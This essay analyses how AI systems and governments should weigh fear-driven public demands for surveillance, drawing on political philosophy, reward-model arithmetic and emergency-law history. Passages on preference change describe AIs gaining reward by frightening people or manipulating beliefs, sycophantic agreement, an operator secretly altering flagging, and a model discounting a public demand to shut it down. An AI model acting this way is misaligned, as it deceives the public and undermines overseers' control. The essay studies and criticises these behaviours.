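The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for disregarding some preferences whatever produced them. He distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about what other people should have or how they should live. Suppose a government tries to satisfy as many preferences as it can, counting everyone's equally, and many citizens adore Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the government counts that wish, Sarah will get more than other people, much as if the constitution had openly favoured her. Counting a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less would similarly put Jews at a disadvantage. Dworkin argued that a government cannot consistently treat everyone's preferences as equally important while also trying to satisfy a preference that some people's should count for more or less.

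On this view, an AI adding up support for scanning should leave out the wish to have a despised minority watched. That could change the result, because Americans in Brooks and Manza's experiments were more willing to support harsh measures against foreigners. But a person may dislike a group and also sincerely believe that it is dangerous, and Dworkin admitted that we cannot reliably separate such motives, even in ourselves. When motives are mixed, he proposed, a restriction may be acceptable if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even in their own eyes. Bag searches at stations might meet that test, but detaining people for crimes they were never going to commit would not.

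Dworkin's argument does not rule out the scanning law itself, because he accepted that the government can impose a restriction on a minority without treating its members as inferior if safety alone justifies it.

Applied strictly, the argument also has an odd result. The AI would leave out the preference of a villager who supports scanning only to protect people in the capital, because that preference is external, but it would count the preference of someone in the capital who cares only about himself. Dworkin could reply that the villager may still vote and campaign for the law. The AI should count the safety of people in the capital because it matters to them, and should not count it again because she cares about them.

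### Evidence and votes

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that a government that ignores someone's external preferences fails to treat her as an equal. Dworkin replied that the objection would hold for votes. If someone casts her only vote for Sarah, an official who discards it cheats her, because she has no other. Preferences are not limited in this way, so a government that ignores her wish for Sarah can still count everything she wants for herself.

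Doubting that a frightened person's preference is good evidence of what would make her life better is also different from taking away her vote. Sen doubted that a hungry person's contentment showed that her life was going well, but he did not propose to disenfranchise her. Elections count the votes of people who are terrified, misinformed or drunk. An adviser could tell a minister that support for scanning is weak evidence that scanning would make people's lives better, and everyone would still have a full vote at the next election.

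The reply that the AI is only assessing evidence fails if the AI's own weighing decides the matter. In a country of 20 million adults, the new supporters number 3.2 million, and giving each of them a quarter of a vote would take away the equivalent of 2.4 million votes. Even if the AI only advises, its discount can have political effects, because governments read polls far more often than they hold elections.

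### Checking and refusing

An AI that asks people to confirm what they want has not yet refused them anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg thought that when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but must respect her choice if it is then voluntary. A second vote on the scanning law could be a check of this kind. The AI would be practicing hard paternalism if the public voted yes again and it still refused for the public's own good, or if it kept asking until it got the answer it preferred.

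Holding a man back for a minute on Mill's bridge does him little harm, but a terrorist might strike while the country waits for its second vote. Asking only the bereaved to confirm their views would also be insulting.

A waiting period is much less insulting if it applies to everyone and voters agreed to it beforehand. The encyclopedia suggests that people who know they give too little weight to the future might agree to a law that makes them wear seat belts. In the same way, a country could decide in a quiet year that certain emergency powers need a second vote, so that nobody would have to judge whether fear was driving the people who asked for them.

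### When the judge is an AI

Doctors, judges and officials already decide whether other people are fit to make their own choices, and they make mistakes. An AI could make the same mistakes on a much larger scale. If all 3.2 million new supporters hold authentic preferences and the assessors wrongly reject one in ten, 320,000 people are wrongly rejected. Thousands of officials would disagree with one another, and someone who met a hostile official could ask to see another. An AI applying one theory of authenticity would tend to wrongly reject the same kind of person every time. For example, if the theory treated anger as a distortion, the AI could reject angry widows throughout the country.

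The AI has not shared the danger either. It does not ride the trains that the terrorists bombed or collect children from school, so it may miss things that are obvious to people who do. But unlike people around Brison, it does not need to explain an attack away to feel safe, so it might listen better.

Accountability is a more serious problem. Voters can remove a minister who calls them hysterical at the next election, but they cannot dismiss an AI, and the company that trained it may be in another country. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing and to whom accountability is owed if such a system fails or disadvantages certain groups. Without an answer, people who thought the AI had misjudged them would have nobody to complain to.

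Users might not notice that the AI had made a judgement. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a way for AI to infer users' motives, warns that AI's authoritative phrasing often masks subjective judgements. "Your support for this law is a trauma response" depends on a theory of autonomy that many philosophers reject, but it sounds like a medical finding.

### Adviser, operator and planner

Mill would let an AI adviser warn people and argue with them, since neither compels them. But if it left a poll out of a minister's briefing because the public seemed to be panicking, it would be managing the minister instead of advising her. The adviser cannot avoid all influence, because it has to list the options in some order. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that any arrangement of choices makes people more likely to choose some of them.

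People may also give an AI adviser too much authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a pattern in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. Users repeatedly asked its permission and frequently adopted its standards as their own. Those conversations were about private life, but a frightened voter might defer to an AI about politics in the same way. If the AI told her that her wish was not really hers and she believed it, she would have replaced one outside influence with another. *Behavior Latticing* suggests letting users edit what a system proposes. A political adviser could at least explain its reasoning so that the voter can reject it.

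*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which examines how language models respond to vulnerable people, describes uncritical compliance with their requests as abandoning a duty of care. But overriding what people ask for erodes their trust, and overly restrictive answers encourage them to leave or find a way round the system. The paper treats vulnerability as arising from a person's situation rather than as a fixed trait. An adviser could likewise tell someone that the weeks after an attack are a difficult time to judge risk, without suggesting that they are a poor judge.

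An operator that secretly flagged fewer people to spare the innocent would not be acting paternalistically towards the law's supporters, because it would be protecting other people. But it would still be deceiving the supporters. It would do better to report how many innocent people it is flagging, or to openly decline to run the system and leave the decision with the people responsible for it.

The planner has the weakest defence against the charge of paternalism. Goertzel called his version a nanny. Like the other two, a planner can protect innocent people by refusing to jail them. But no minister can ignore its doubts about the public, and nobody votes after the planner has weighed the evidence. To remain a soft paternalist, it would have to carry out a choice that people had confirmed, even if it thought the choice disastrous, at least when only those people would suffer. If it kept the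 right to refuse such choices, it would be a hard paternalist with power over everyone.

### Fear that favours liberty

Opponents of surveillance have an obvious motive for deciding that its supporters are reasoning poorly. They could discount the preferences of people who want surveillance out of fear, then accept those of equally frightened people who want it ended. People can panic about government power too, and comfort can make them dismiss dangers they have never faced. A principled AI would have to apply the same standard to all of these preferences.

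Even a consistent rule may not be neutral. Suppose that for a year after any dramatic event, the AI counts half the vote of anyone who has changed sides towards their old view and half towards their new one. A month after the attack, it counts 48 per cent for the scanning law and 52 per cent against, so the law fails. Now suppose the law is already in force with 56 per cent support when newspapers reveal that the police have been reading journalists' messages. Ten in every 100 voters turn against it, which leaves 46 for and 54 against. The AI counts 51 for and 49 against, so the scanning continues. It has treated the two fears alike, but both times it has favoured keeping the law as it was before the shock.

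The rule also treats people's earlier views as the standard, although comfort may have distorted them. A country that had gone forty years without an attack might have underestimated the danger for most of that time. To correct for complacency as well, the AI would need to know what people would think if neither fear nor comfort had influenced them. Nobody has ever held such an opinion, so the AI would have to choose the size of the correction itself.

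An AI could treat the two demands differently without judging anyone's state of mind. People who demand that others be detained are asking for more than people who demand to be left alone, so the AI could expect stronger evidence and wider agreement before helping them, whether they were frightened or calm. This is a judgement about the value of liberty. Supporters of the law could dispute it without first proving that they knew their own minds, for instance by pointing out that people who die in bombings also wanted to be left alone.

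## How AI systems take in public preferences and respond to a sudden shift

Public fear can change what an AI does even if nobody has given it a rule about fear. Public opinion reaches AI systems through the ratings that developers use in training, the instructions of the companies and governments that run the systems, and organised public consultations.

Researchers call the task of making AI act on human intentions, preferences or values "alignment". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most existing methods assume people's preferences stay the same. In the invented country, 16 per cent of people changed their preferences within a month.

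### Ratings from a frightened month

The best-known way of training a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any answer. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well.

Suppose the raters hold the same views as the invented country, and compare an answer that favours the scanning law with one that criticises it. A common kind of reward model assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

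P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Before the attack, 40 per cent of people choose the favourable answer, so it scores 0.41 below the critical one. A month later, 56 per cent choose it, so it scores 0.24 above. A model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would switch completely from criticising the law to favouring it, although only 16 per cent of people had changed their minds. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which makes the switch less extreme.

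Older ratings also dampen the effect. If a developer combines twelve equal months of ratings and raters were frightened in only one of them, about 41 per cent of the choices favour the law and the critical answer still scores higher. Ratings from the month of fear would have to make up more than five eighths of the total to reverse the result. Some researchers have proposed giving recent choices more weight because preferences change, but that would weaken this protection.

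However, developers seldom ask raters to judge laws. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers usually ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater who supports scanning can still mark down an answer that exaggerates its benefits. But fear might change what he considers harmless. An explanation of how to encrypt messages could seem useful before a bombing and dangerous after it.

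A model can also respond to fear without any new ratings. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) describes evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who need correcting, because people reward agreement. A model that had learned this before the attack could tell a frightened user that same day that she is right to want everyone's messages scanned, and then tell her neighbour, who is afraid of the police, that he is right to oppose the scanning.

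### Ratings change when nothing has happened

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral answers vary by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as number of children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. They invited participants to five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

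On average, people changed their answer about the same pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was harder. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. They compared 147 people who were relatively stable, both in their answers and in how they seemed to weigh the features, with 153 who were unstable in both. For one type of model, trained separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that was trained on everyone's choices together. In three of four tests, the individual models' predictions for the unstable group also got worse the further they were from the training data.

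Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which, so developers should also ask people for their reasons.

The sessions covered two weeks at most and no disaster occurred, so the results do not show how fear affects ratings. But they do show why an AI needs a baseline for how often answers change in ordinary times. Suppose one answer in ten about the scanning law changes for no lasting reason. If pollsters interviewed the same 100 calm people twice, 6 of the 60 opponents would become supporters and 4 of the 40 supporters would become opponents. An AI that attributed all new support to fear would wrongly classify those 6 new supporters as frightened.

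### Instructions from companies and governments

A sudden shift in public preferences can reach an AI system fastest through its instructions. A company or government agency that runs a model usually gives it standing instructions and can rewrite them within an hour of an attack. A minister who wants a police system to flag more people does not have to wait for new ratings or an opinion poll.

The effect of an instruction can also change without anyone rewriting it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for writing values as plain text without specifying what the words require. In their example, a model has been instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas and leave the student to do the rest. "Keep the public safe" is at least as vague,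 and a model that has read alarming news could interpret it more strictly than it did the day before.

Developers limit what their customers can instruct a model to do. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. That right covers a user's wish to have their own messages scanned, but not a wish to have everyone else's scanned. Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still hold the people in power to account, and whether those people are acting openly. A scanning law that parliament had debated and courts could review would do fairly well by these standards, but secret scanning of journalists' messages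 would not.

OpenAI has a more direct rule. The late-2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed mass surveillance among the severe harms that the models should never facilitate. Reading every private message in a country would seem to qualify, however many people wanted it. The rule protects strongly against a frightened majority, but it depends on what OpenAI counts as mass surveillance, and the company can revise the document.

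Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control of AI above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code could stop a model from taking extra powers in an emergency, but would do less to protect people if the officials in control were frightened too.

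Anthropic also prioritises human oversight of AI, generally even over Claude's ethical judgement, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude could therefore openly decline to run the scanning system, but should not secretly undermine it. All three companies' rules depend mainly on who is deciding, how they decide and what they ask for, so a frightened majority would get much the same treatment as a calm one.

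### Asking the public

Some developers consult the public about how their models should behave, for example by inviting people to propose principles and vote on them. If such a consultation closed a month after an attack, the results could govern a model long after most people had calmed down.

People also tend to answer in slogans. Edelman and colleagues give the examples "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values", and note that a slogan may express loyalty to a political group or stand for a more complicated concern. To find out which, they recommend a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who began by quoting the Bible ended up talking about whether the girl could consult mentors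 with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to identify the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value did not win.

After an attack, an interview of this kind might reveal that someone who says "never again" mainly wants the police to act on the warnings they already receive. A government could do that without reading everyone's messages. But frightened people might judge it wiser to put safety before privacy, and the method would then record a judgement driven by fear as wisdom. Edelman and colleagues do not report testing the method before and after a shock. The model that conducts the interviews could also steer people towards particular answers.

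Organised consultation is slow, which gives fear time to fade. Edelman and colleagues see slow democratic feedback as a problem, because AI systems can act much faster than regulators can respond. They suggest AI representatives that would use people's underlying values to infer what they would want in a new situation. Such a representative could respond within minutes of an attack. If it relied on values people had expressed in a calm year, their fear would influence it less, but it would also miss anything they had just learned about the danger. It could act on their panic before they had time to reconsider if it updated from that day's messages.

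Edelman and colleagues want AI to tell a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. That would have been hard in July 2005, when Londoners were learning about a real danger and reading alarming newspapers at the same time.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect record of public opinion would not determine how far an AI should follow it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons not to align AI with revealed preferences, the ones people show through their behaviour. People sometimes want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and those with few opportunities may learn to want little. Gabriel takes the last point from Sen. An AI that learned from such people's choices could mistake the results of discrimination for what they really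 want.

He also points out that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people face, so an AI has little evidence about rare situations such as emergencies. In a country that had gone forty years without an attack, the first good evidence of how people behave after one would come from the month when they were frightened.

An AI could instead follow the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational, but Gabriel notes that a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Alternatively, it could serve people's interests, such as health, security and autonomy. But punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence might be in a society's interest and could still be wrong. The same objection applies to detaining innocent people under the scanning law. Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair and that can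 combine respect for people's wishes with limits such as rights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI should not treat a preference as final. If someone's preferences adapt to oppressive conditions, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old, and the preferences alone do not show which set the AI should follow. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do rather than as the final standard.

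Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant admits it is unsure what a person values, helps her make an informed choice, and respects other people's values as well as hers. It might try to dissuade her if she wishes harm on someone out of anger, and refuse if she asks it to harm them directly. This is sensible guidance for an AI that advises angry and frightened people.

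It is less helpful for an AI that operates a police system, because the people it flags have at least as much at stake as those it serves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for each role. But if they negotiated a month after an attack, many of them would be frightened.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, as far as their wishes then agreed. This resembles the information test, except that the AI predicts what all of humanity would want instead of informing people and asking them. If people's wishes about the scanning law still conflicted under those conditions, the AI would have no agreed wish to act on.

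Nobody could check the AI's predictions by asking the idealised people. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing one idealised standpoint as correct is itself a moral decision that needs a defence. Kazeev and Phan object that idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deception, in which case the AI would deceive people.

Kazeev and Phan instead propose a minimum standard that applies whatever people prefer. It requires an AI to aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Beyond that, the AI can adapt to different cultures and values. They argue that the standard reflects what people aspire to, since people say they want honest AI even though they reward flattery in the moment. They respond to the objection that this is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often supported discrimination, so a legitimate process does not guarantee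 good values.

After an attack, an adviser that met these requirements would have to report the true risk and the likely number of false alarms, even to people who did not want to hear them. It also could not lie to calm the public, because Kazeev and Phan regard deceiving people for their own good as the counterpart of flattering them. But a lawful scanning scheme with honestly reported error rates might satisfy every requirement. The choice between privacy and safety looks like one of the trade-offs that Kazeev and Phan leave to people's differing values, so these minimum requirements would make the debate better informed but would not settle it.

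### When the AI changes what people want

An AI can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In the invented country, the scanning system flags 180 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people. If the government announced that AI had identified more than 20,000 suspected terrorists, people might believe there were a hundred times as many plotters as there really are. The false alarms would then increase demand for the system.

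Carroll and colleagues developed a mathematical model of this problem. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, an AI's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Their model adds a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and θ determines the reward function, R_θ. If no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, somebody has to decide which of those functions should count.

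In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them and gives the AI −100 points, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who gives it 100 points every time it shows him more. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's scores will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Fear could work in the same way. Suppose a calm public gives an AI 5 points a week, and a frightened public, grateful for protection, gives it 8. If the AI frightens people, it loses 25 points in the first week. If they stay frightened, it recovers the loss within nine more weeks and is better off from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with one irreversible change. If the change would raise the AI's long-run average score above anything it could achieve otherwise, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Planning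 only one step ahead does not remove the problem, since clickbait can win immediate attention but reduce later trust.

Evidence already exists that digital systems can influence emotions on a large scale. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed altered the emotions they expressed. The effect on each user was tiny, and the experiment does not show that AI could create lasting support for surveillance.

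Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person an AI should serve. The table applies them to a citizen who opposed scanning before the attack, supports it a month later, and will oppose it again within a year if the AI does not influence her.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The AI scans while she is afraid, and may gain by keeping her afraid |
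| Final reward | Hers at the end | The AI may do anything that she can later be brought to approve |
| Initial reward | Hers when the AI first learned her preferences | It never scans if it learned them before the attack, and goes on scanning if it learned them a month after |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have made over time without the AI | It scans during the months when she would have been afraid anyway |
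| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, as long as the AI does not alter how her views develop | It scans while she is afraid, but only if scanning would not change her views |
| Myopic reward | Hers at this moment, with no regard to later ones | It scans while she is afraid, and does not plan to keep her afraid |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has chosen as correct | It depends on who chooses |
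| ParetoUD | Every version of her | It does not scan, because her calm self would rather it did nothing |

Each rule either leaves the AI with some incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be much use. The rules based on natural change would also fail to discount the public's fear after an attack. They count any change that would have happened without the AI as natural, so they would stop the AI itself from frightening the public but would not discount fear caused by a bomb or a tabloid campaign.

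The strictest rule, ParetoUD, would protect the preferences the citizen held while calm, but it would also stop the AI from acting on a real danger that she had once underestimated. Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Like the rule that split people's votes between their old and new views, it favours the existing arrangement.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how it does so. One limit compares the preferences people would be expected to have under the AI's policy, π, with those they would have under a baseline policy, π₀. The distance between them, Δ, must stay below a maximum at every step, and the total must stay within a budget, B:

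Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ δ_max for every t, and Σ Δ_t ≤ B

The per-step maximum prevents sudden changes, and the budget prevents large changes that build up slowly. Kanwal and Tran also want an AI to avoid adding to the factual errors behind people's preferences, avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and act in ways those people would still endorse in hindsight. When the AI is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

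The rule about factual errors would forbid the scanning system from presenting 20,000 false alarms as terrorists. Keeping options open would favour measures that a country could easily end. Judging measures in hindsight is a weaker safeguard, since people who had grown used to surveillance might endorse it.

These proposals are an untested sketch, and Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large any limit should be. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. It would also be inadequate if a government had frightened the public before the AI arrived.

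### When the public wants to restrict AI

A frightened public may want less AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. This worry grew over several years without a single disaster behind it, so it does not look like a sudden panic.

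Suppose that an AI system causes a disaster and, a month later, 56 per cent of people want the government to shut down all similar systems. If one of those systems gave their demand less weight because they were afraid, it would be judging its own case. It would have a conflict of interest even if it had no feelings and no wish to survive, because its developer trains it, writes many of its rules and would lose money if the government shut it down. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could also lead it to treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

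A human judge with a stake in a case would step aside, but an AI cannot solve the problem by passing the case to another AI, because the shutdown would probably cover that one too. It can report the facts, disclose who made it and what they stand to lose, and leave the weighing to people. Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules on human control would also suggest this. If a model could disregard an order to stop because the people who gave it were frightened, they could stop it only when they were calm, and they would have good reason to be frightened of a dangerous model.

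Mistakes about the two kinds of demand also have different consequences. A needless restriction on AI can do serious harm, for instance by delaying a new medical treatment, but a government can usually lift it. Needless AI control of people harms the people it flags and may make it harder for them to campaign against that control. Some restrictions on AI would themselves require surveillance, such as searching people's computers for banned models. An AI should treat that part of the demand like any other request to watch people.

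If the public wants scanning, however, the developer benefits because it can sell the scanning system. A biased model might therefore treat fear-driven support for scanning as the will of the people, but fear-driven support for restricting AI as hysteria. Auditors could test for this by showing a model two sets of polls with the same rise in support after equally deadly disasters, changing only whether the public wanted AI to restrict people or the government to restrict AI. If its answers cast doubt on people's state of mind only when they wanted to restrict AI, nobody should rely on its judgement when the public wants AI to restrict people.

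## How to weigh a demand made after a crisis

A minister who has to answer a frightened public next week cannot wait for philosophers to agree on whether demands made in fear are authentic, and she may not need to. She can compare the consequences of acting if people later change their minds with those of waiting if they don't.

### A rule with three numbers

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Let q be the chance that people would withdraw their demand on reflection. L is the loss if they would withdraw it but the government has already built the system and the system stays. D is the harm from delay if the demand would have stood, for instance because terrorists strike again in the meantime. Acting now has an expected loss of q × L, and waiting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × D, so waiting is better when:

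qL > (1 − q)D

An expiry clause reduces L because people live with an unwanted system only until a set date. Suppose it cuts L from 100 to 20. If there is a chance r that the clause fails and the system stays, L averages 20 + 80r. The table uses q = 0.3.

| Situation | Loss from acting | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, D = 20 | 30 | 14 | Wait |
| L = 100, D = 100 | 30 | 70 | Act |
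| Expiry clause that always works, D = 20 | 6 | 14 | Act temporarily |
| Expiry clause that fails three times in four, D = 20 | 24 | 14 | Wait |

When D is 20, acting temporarily has an expected loss of 6 + 24r, so it is better than waiting only if r is below one third.

The tests of authenticity affect only the estimate of q, and the four answers are the same for any value of q between 0.2 and 0.5. An AI could spend months interviewing the new supporters of the scanning law, revise its estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, and still give the minister the same advice. Whether the government can remove the system, and how much harm a delay would do, can matter more than whether the demand is authentic.

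### What the rule leaves out

The rule's most serious omission is the harm to people who object. L counts only if the public turns against the system, but an innocent person who is detained suffers just as much when the law is popular. The rule could include a further loss, H, for harm to people who never agreed. In the second row of the table, the loss from acting would then be 30 + H, and waiting would be better once H passed 40. But a right that can be overridden whenever doing so reduces the total loss is hardly a right. If detaining people for crimes they have not committed violates their rights, the government should rule it out first and use the calculation only to choose among the remaining measures.

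The rule also assumes that delay does no harm if people would have withdrawn the demand. But bombs can kill people during the delay whether or not the public would have kept the demand on reflection. A minister could correct for this by counting the expected deaths from waiting in both cases, which would strengthen the case for acting.

A minister who wants the law and supplies the numbers can always choose a D large enough to justify it, and may say that the evidence for that figure is secret. An AI adviser should therefore give a range for each quantity and show which values would change its advice. It should also estimate q before the system starts running, because people tend to accept measures once they exist.

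### Waiting, and agreeing in advance to wait

A cooling-off period is the simplest way to find out whether a demand will last. Shoppers in the European Union have 14 days to return most things they buy online. A parliament could similarly vote on a surveillance law twice, some weeks apart. But fear faded within a month of the attack on Glasgow airport and lasted more than four months after the London bombings, so any fixed period will be too long for some attacks and too short for others.

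A less intrusive measure can reduce the harm of waiting. In the second row of the table, D is 100 and the government should act. Suppose the government could immediately let the police scan named suspects' messages with a judge's permission, and this prevented most of the attacks that scanning everyone would prevent. D might then fall to 30. The expected loss from waiting would fall to 21, against 30 for acting, so waiting would be better as long as the milder measure did less than 9 points of harm. The government would also learn how many supporters of the full law are satisfied with the milder measure.

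People who expect to judge badly can bind themselves beforehand. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Psychiatrists call a similar agreement a "Ulysses contract". For example, a person with bipolar disorder might ask, while well, to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses treatment then. Asking people to confirm a wish is less paternalistic if they have agreed beforehand to be asked, as they have here.

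Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do, but a country doesn't know what the next attack will be like, so it makes more sense to bind the country to a procedure than to a ban on particular measures. Ulysses also couldn't go back on his decision, because he was tied to the mast and his crew had wax in their ears. A parliament that has promised to wait can usually repeal the promise by a simple majority on the day after the attack, unless the promise is in a constitution. Elster, who made Ulysses a standard example of self-binding in 1979, later conceded that the people who write constitutions are often binding others rather than themselves. Someone who was 12 when her country adopted the rule, for example, had no say in it.

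### Rising majorities

The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He thinks terrorism seldom threatens the existence of a Western state, so emergency powers should aim to reassure people that the government is in control and acting to prevent a second attack. In his view, public fear is a legitimate reason for exceptional measures, but only for a short time.

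The government could act alone for a week, or for two at most if the legislature was not sitting. After that the emergency would end unless legislators voted to continue it, and each renewal would need a larger majority:

| Period | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than 50% |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" forces a public debate every two months and lets a smaller minority end the emergency each time. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers cautiously. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it in the first frightened weeks, when they could not have stopped it anyway, and later refuse to extend it on the grounds that they have already supported it twice.

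If legislators in the invented country vote as the public would, the scanning law passes with 56 per cent a month after the attack but fails at its first renewal, which requires 60. Nobody has to decide whose fear distorted their judgement, and everyone's vote counts equally. But the procedure does not distinguish a passing panic from a correct judgement about a lasting danger. At the last stage, just over a fifth of legislators could end a measure that the country still needed.

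Ackerman contrasts his plan with Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely. His model for a stricter limit is the Roman Republic, whose dictators served for six months and could not be reappointed. About ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none exceeded the limit. Sulla and Caesar, who had armies behind them, later revived the office without it.

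Ackerman also wants the government to compensate the innocent people it detains. If it paid 200 dollars a day to each of the 20,000 people the scanning system wrongly flags, detaining them for a month would cost 120 million dollars in compensation. Legislators would then have to approve a budget that reflects part of the harm, though money does not undo a violation of somebody's rights.

Ackerman accepts that his design could not pass as an amendment to the US constitution, and suggests enacting much of it as an ordinary statute. The title of Vermeule's (2011) reply, *Self-Defeating Proposals*, points to an obvious difficulty, which is that the politicians who would have to adopt such limits are the ones they are meant to restrain. They might do so in a quiet year, when none of them knows who will be in power after the next attack. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*,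 are hostile to the whole "season for talk" of leaving the constitution behind in times of peril.

A government can also avoid the rising supermajority requirements by putting the same powers into an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority. France did something close to this in 2017.

### The Patriot Act

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Supporters of expiry clauses hope they will lead legislators to reconsider each power in a calmer mood. Congress did debate the provisions, but in 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered business records and "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress renewed these two several times, along with a 2004 provision on "lone wolf" suspects that also had an expiry date.

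The later record is more encouraging, because an expiry date gave reformers a chance to bargain. Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power, Section 215, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the three provisions came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, that law extended the powers but put new limits on surveillance.

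On 15 March 2020 the three provisions expired again. The next day the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell (2020), in *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020*, urged senators to restore them, and the House had already passed a bill to do so. But lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Because of the expiry clause, this deadlock ended the powers even though Congress had not decided that the country no longer needed them. Without the clause, the same deadlock would have kept them in force.

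The law still allowed agents to use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and the Department of Justice confirmed that it had relied on this exception in a limited number of cases. It also said that the FBI had not used the powers in newer investigations or claimed presidential authority to do the same things. Expiry therefore seems to have changed what agents did. But federal agencies keep most of what the Patriot Act gave them, according to *PATRIOT Act*, a summary by the campaign group EPIC.

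Counting all 14 permanent provisions as failures would be too harsh, because r in the rule is the chance that a system stays although people no longer want it. Some of the 14 were technical changes that few people opposed, and in 2011 most Americans still said it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism. Renewal shows that a clause did not end a power, but whether the clause should have ended it depends on what people would have thought on reflection, which nobody knows.

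### French emergency powers

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency. It let the police search homes without a judge's permission and let the interior minister confine people to their homes. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years.

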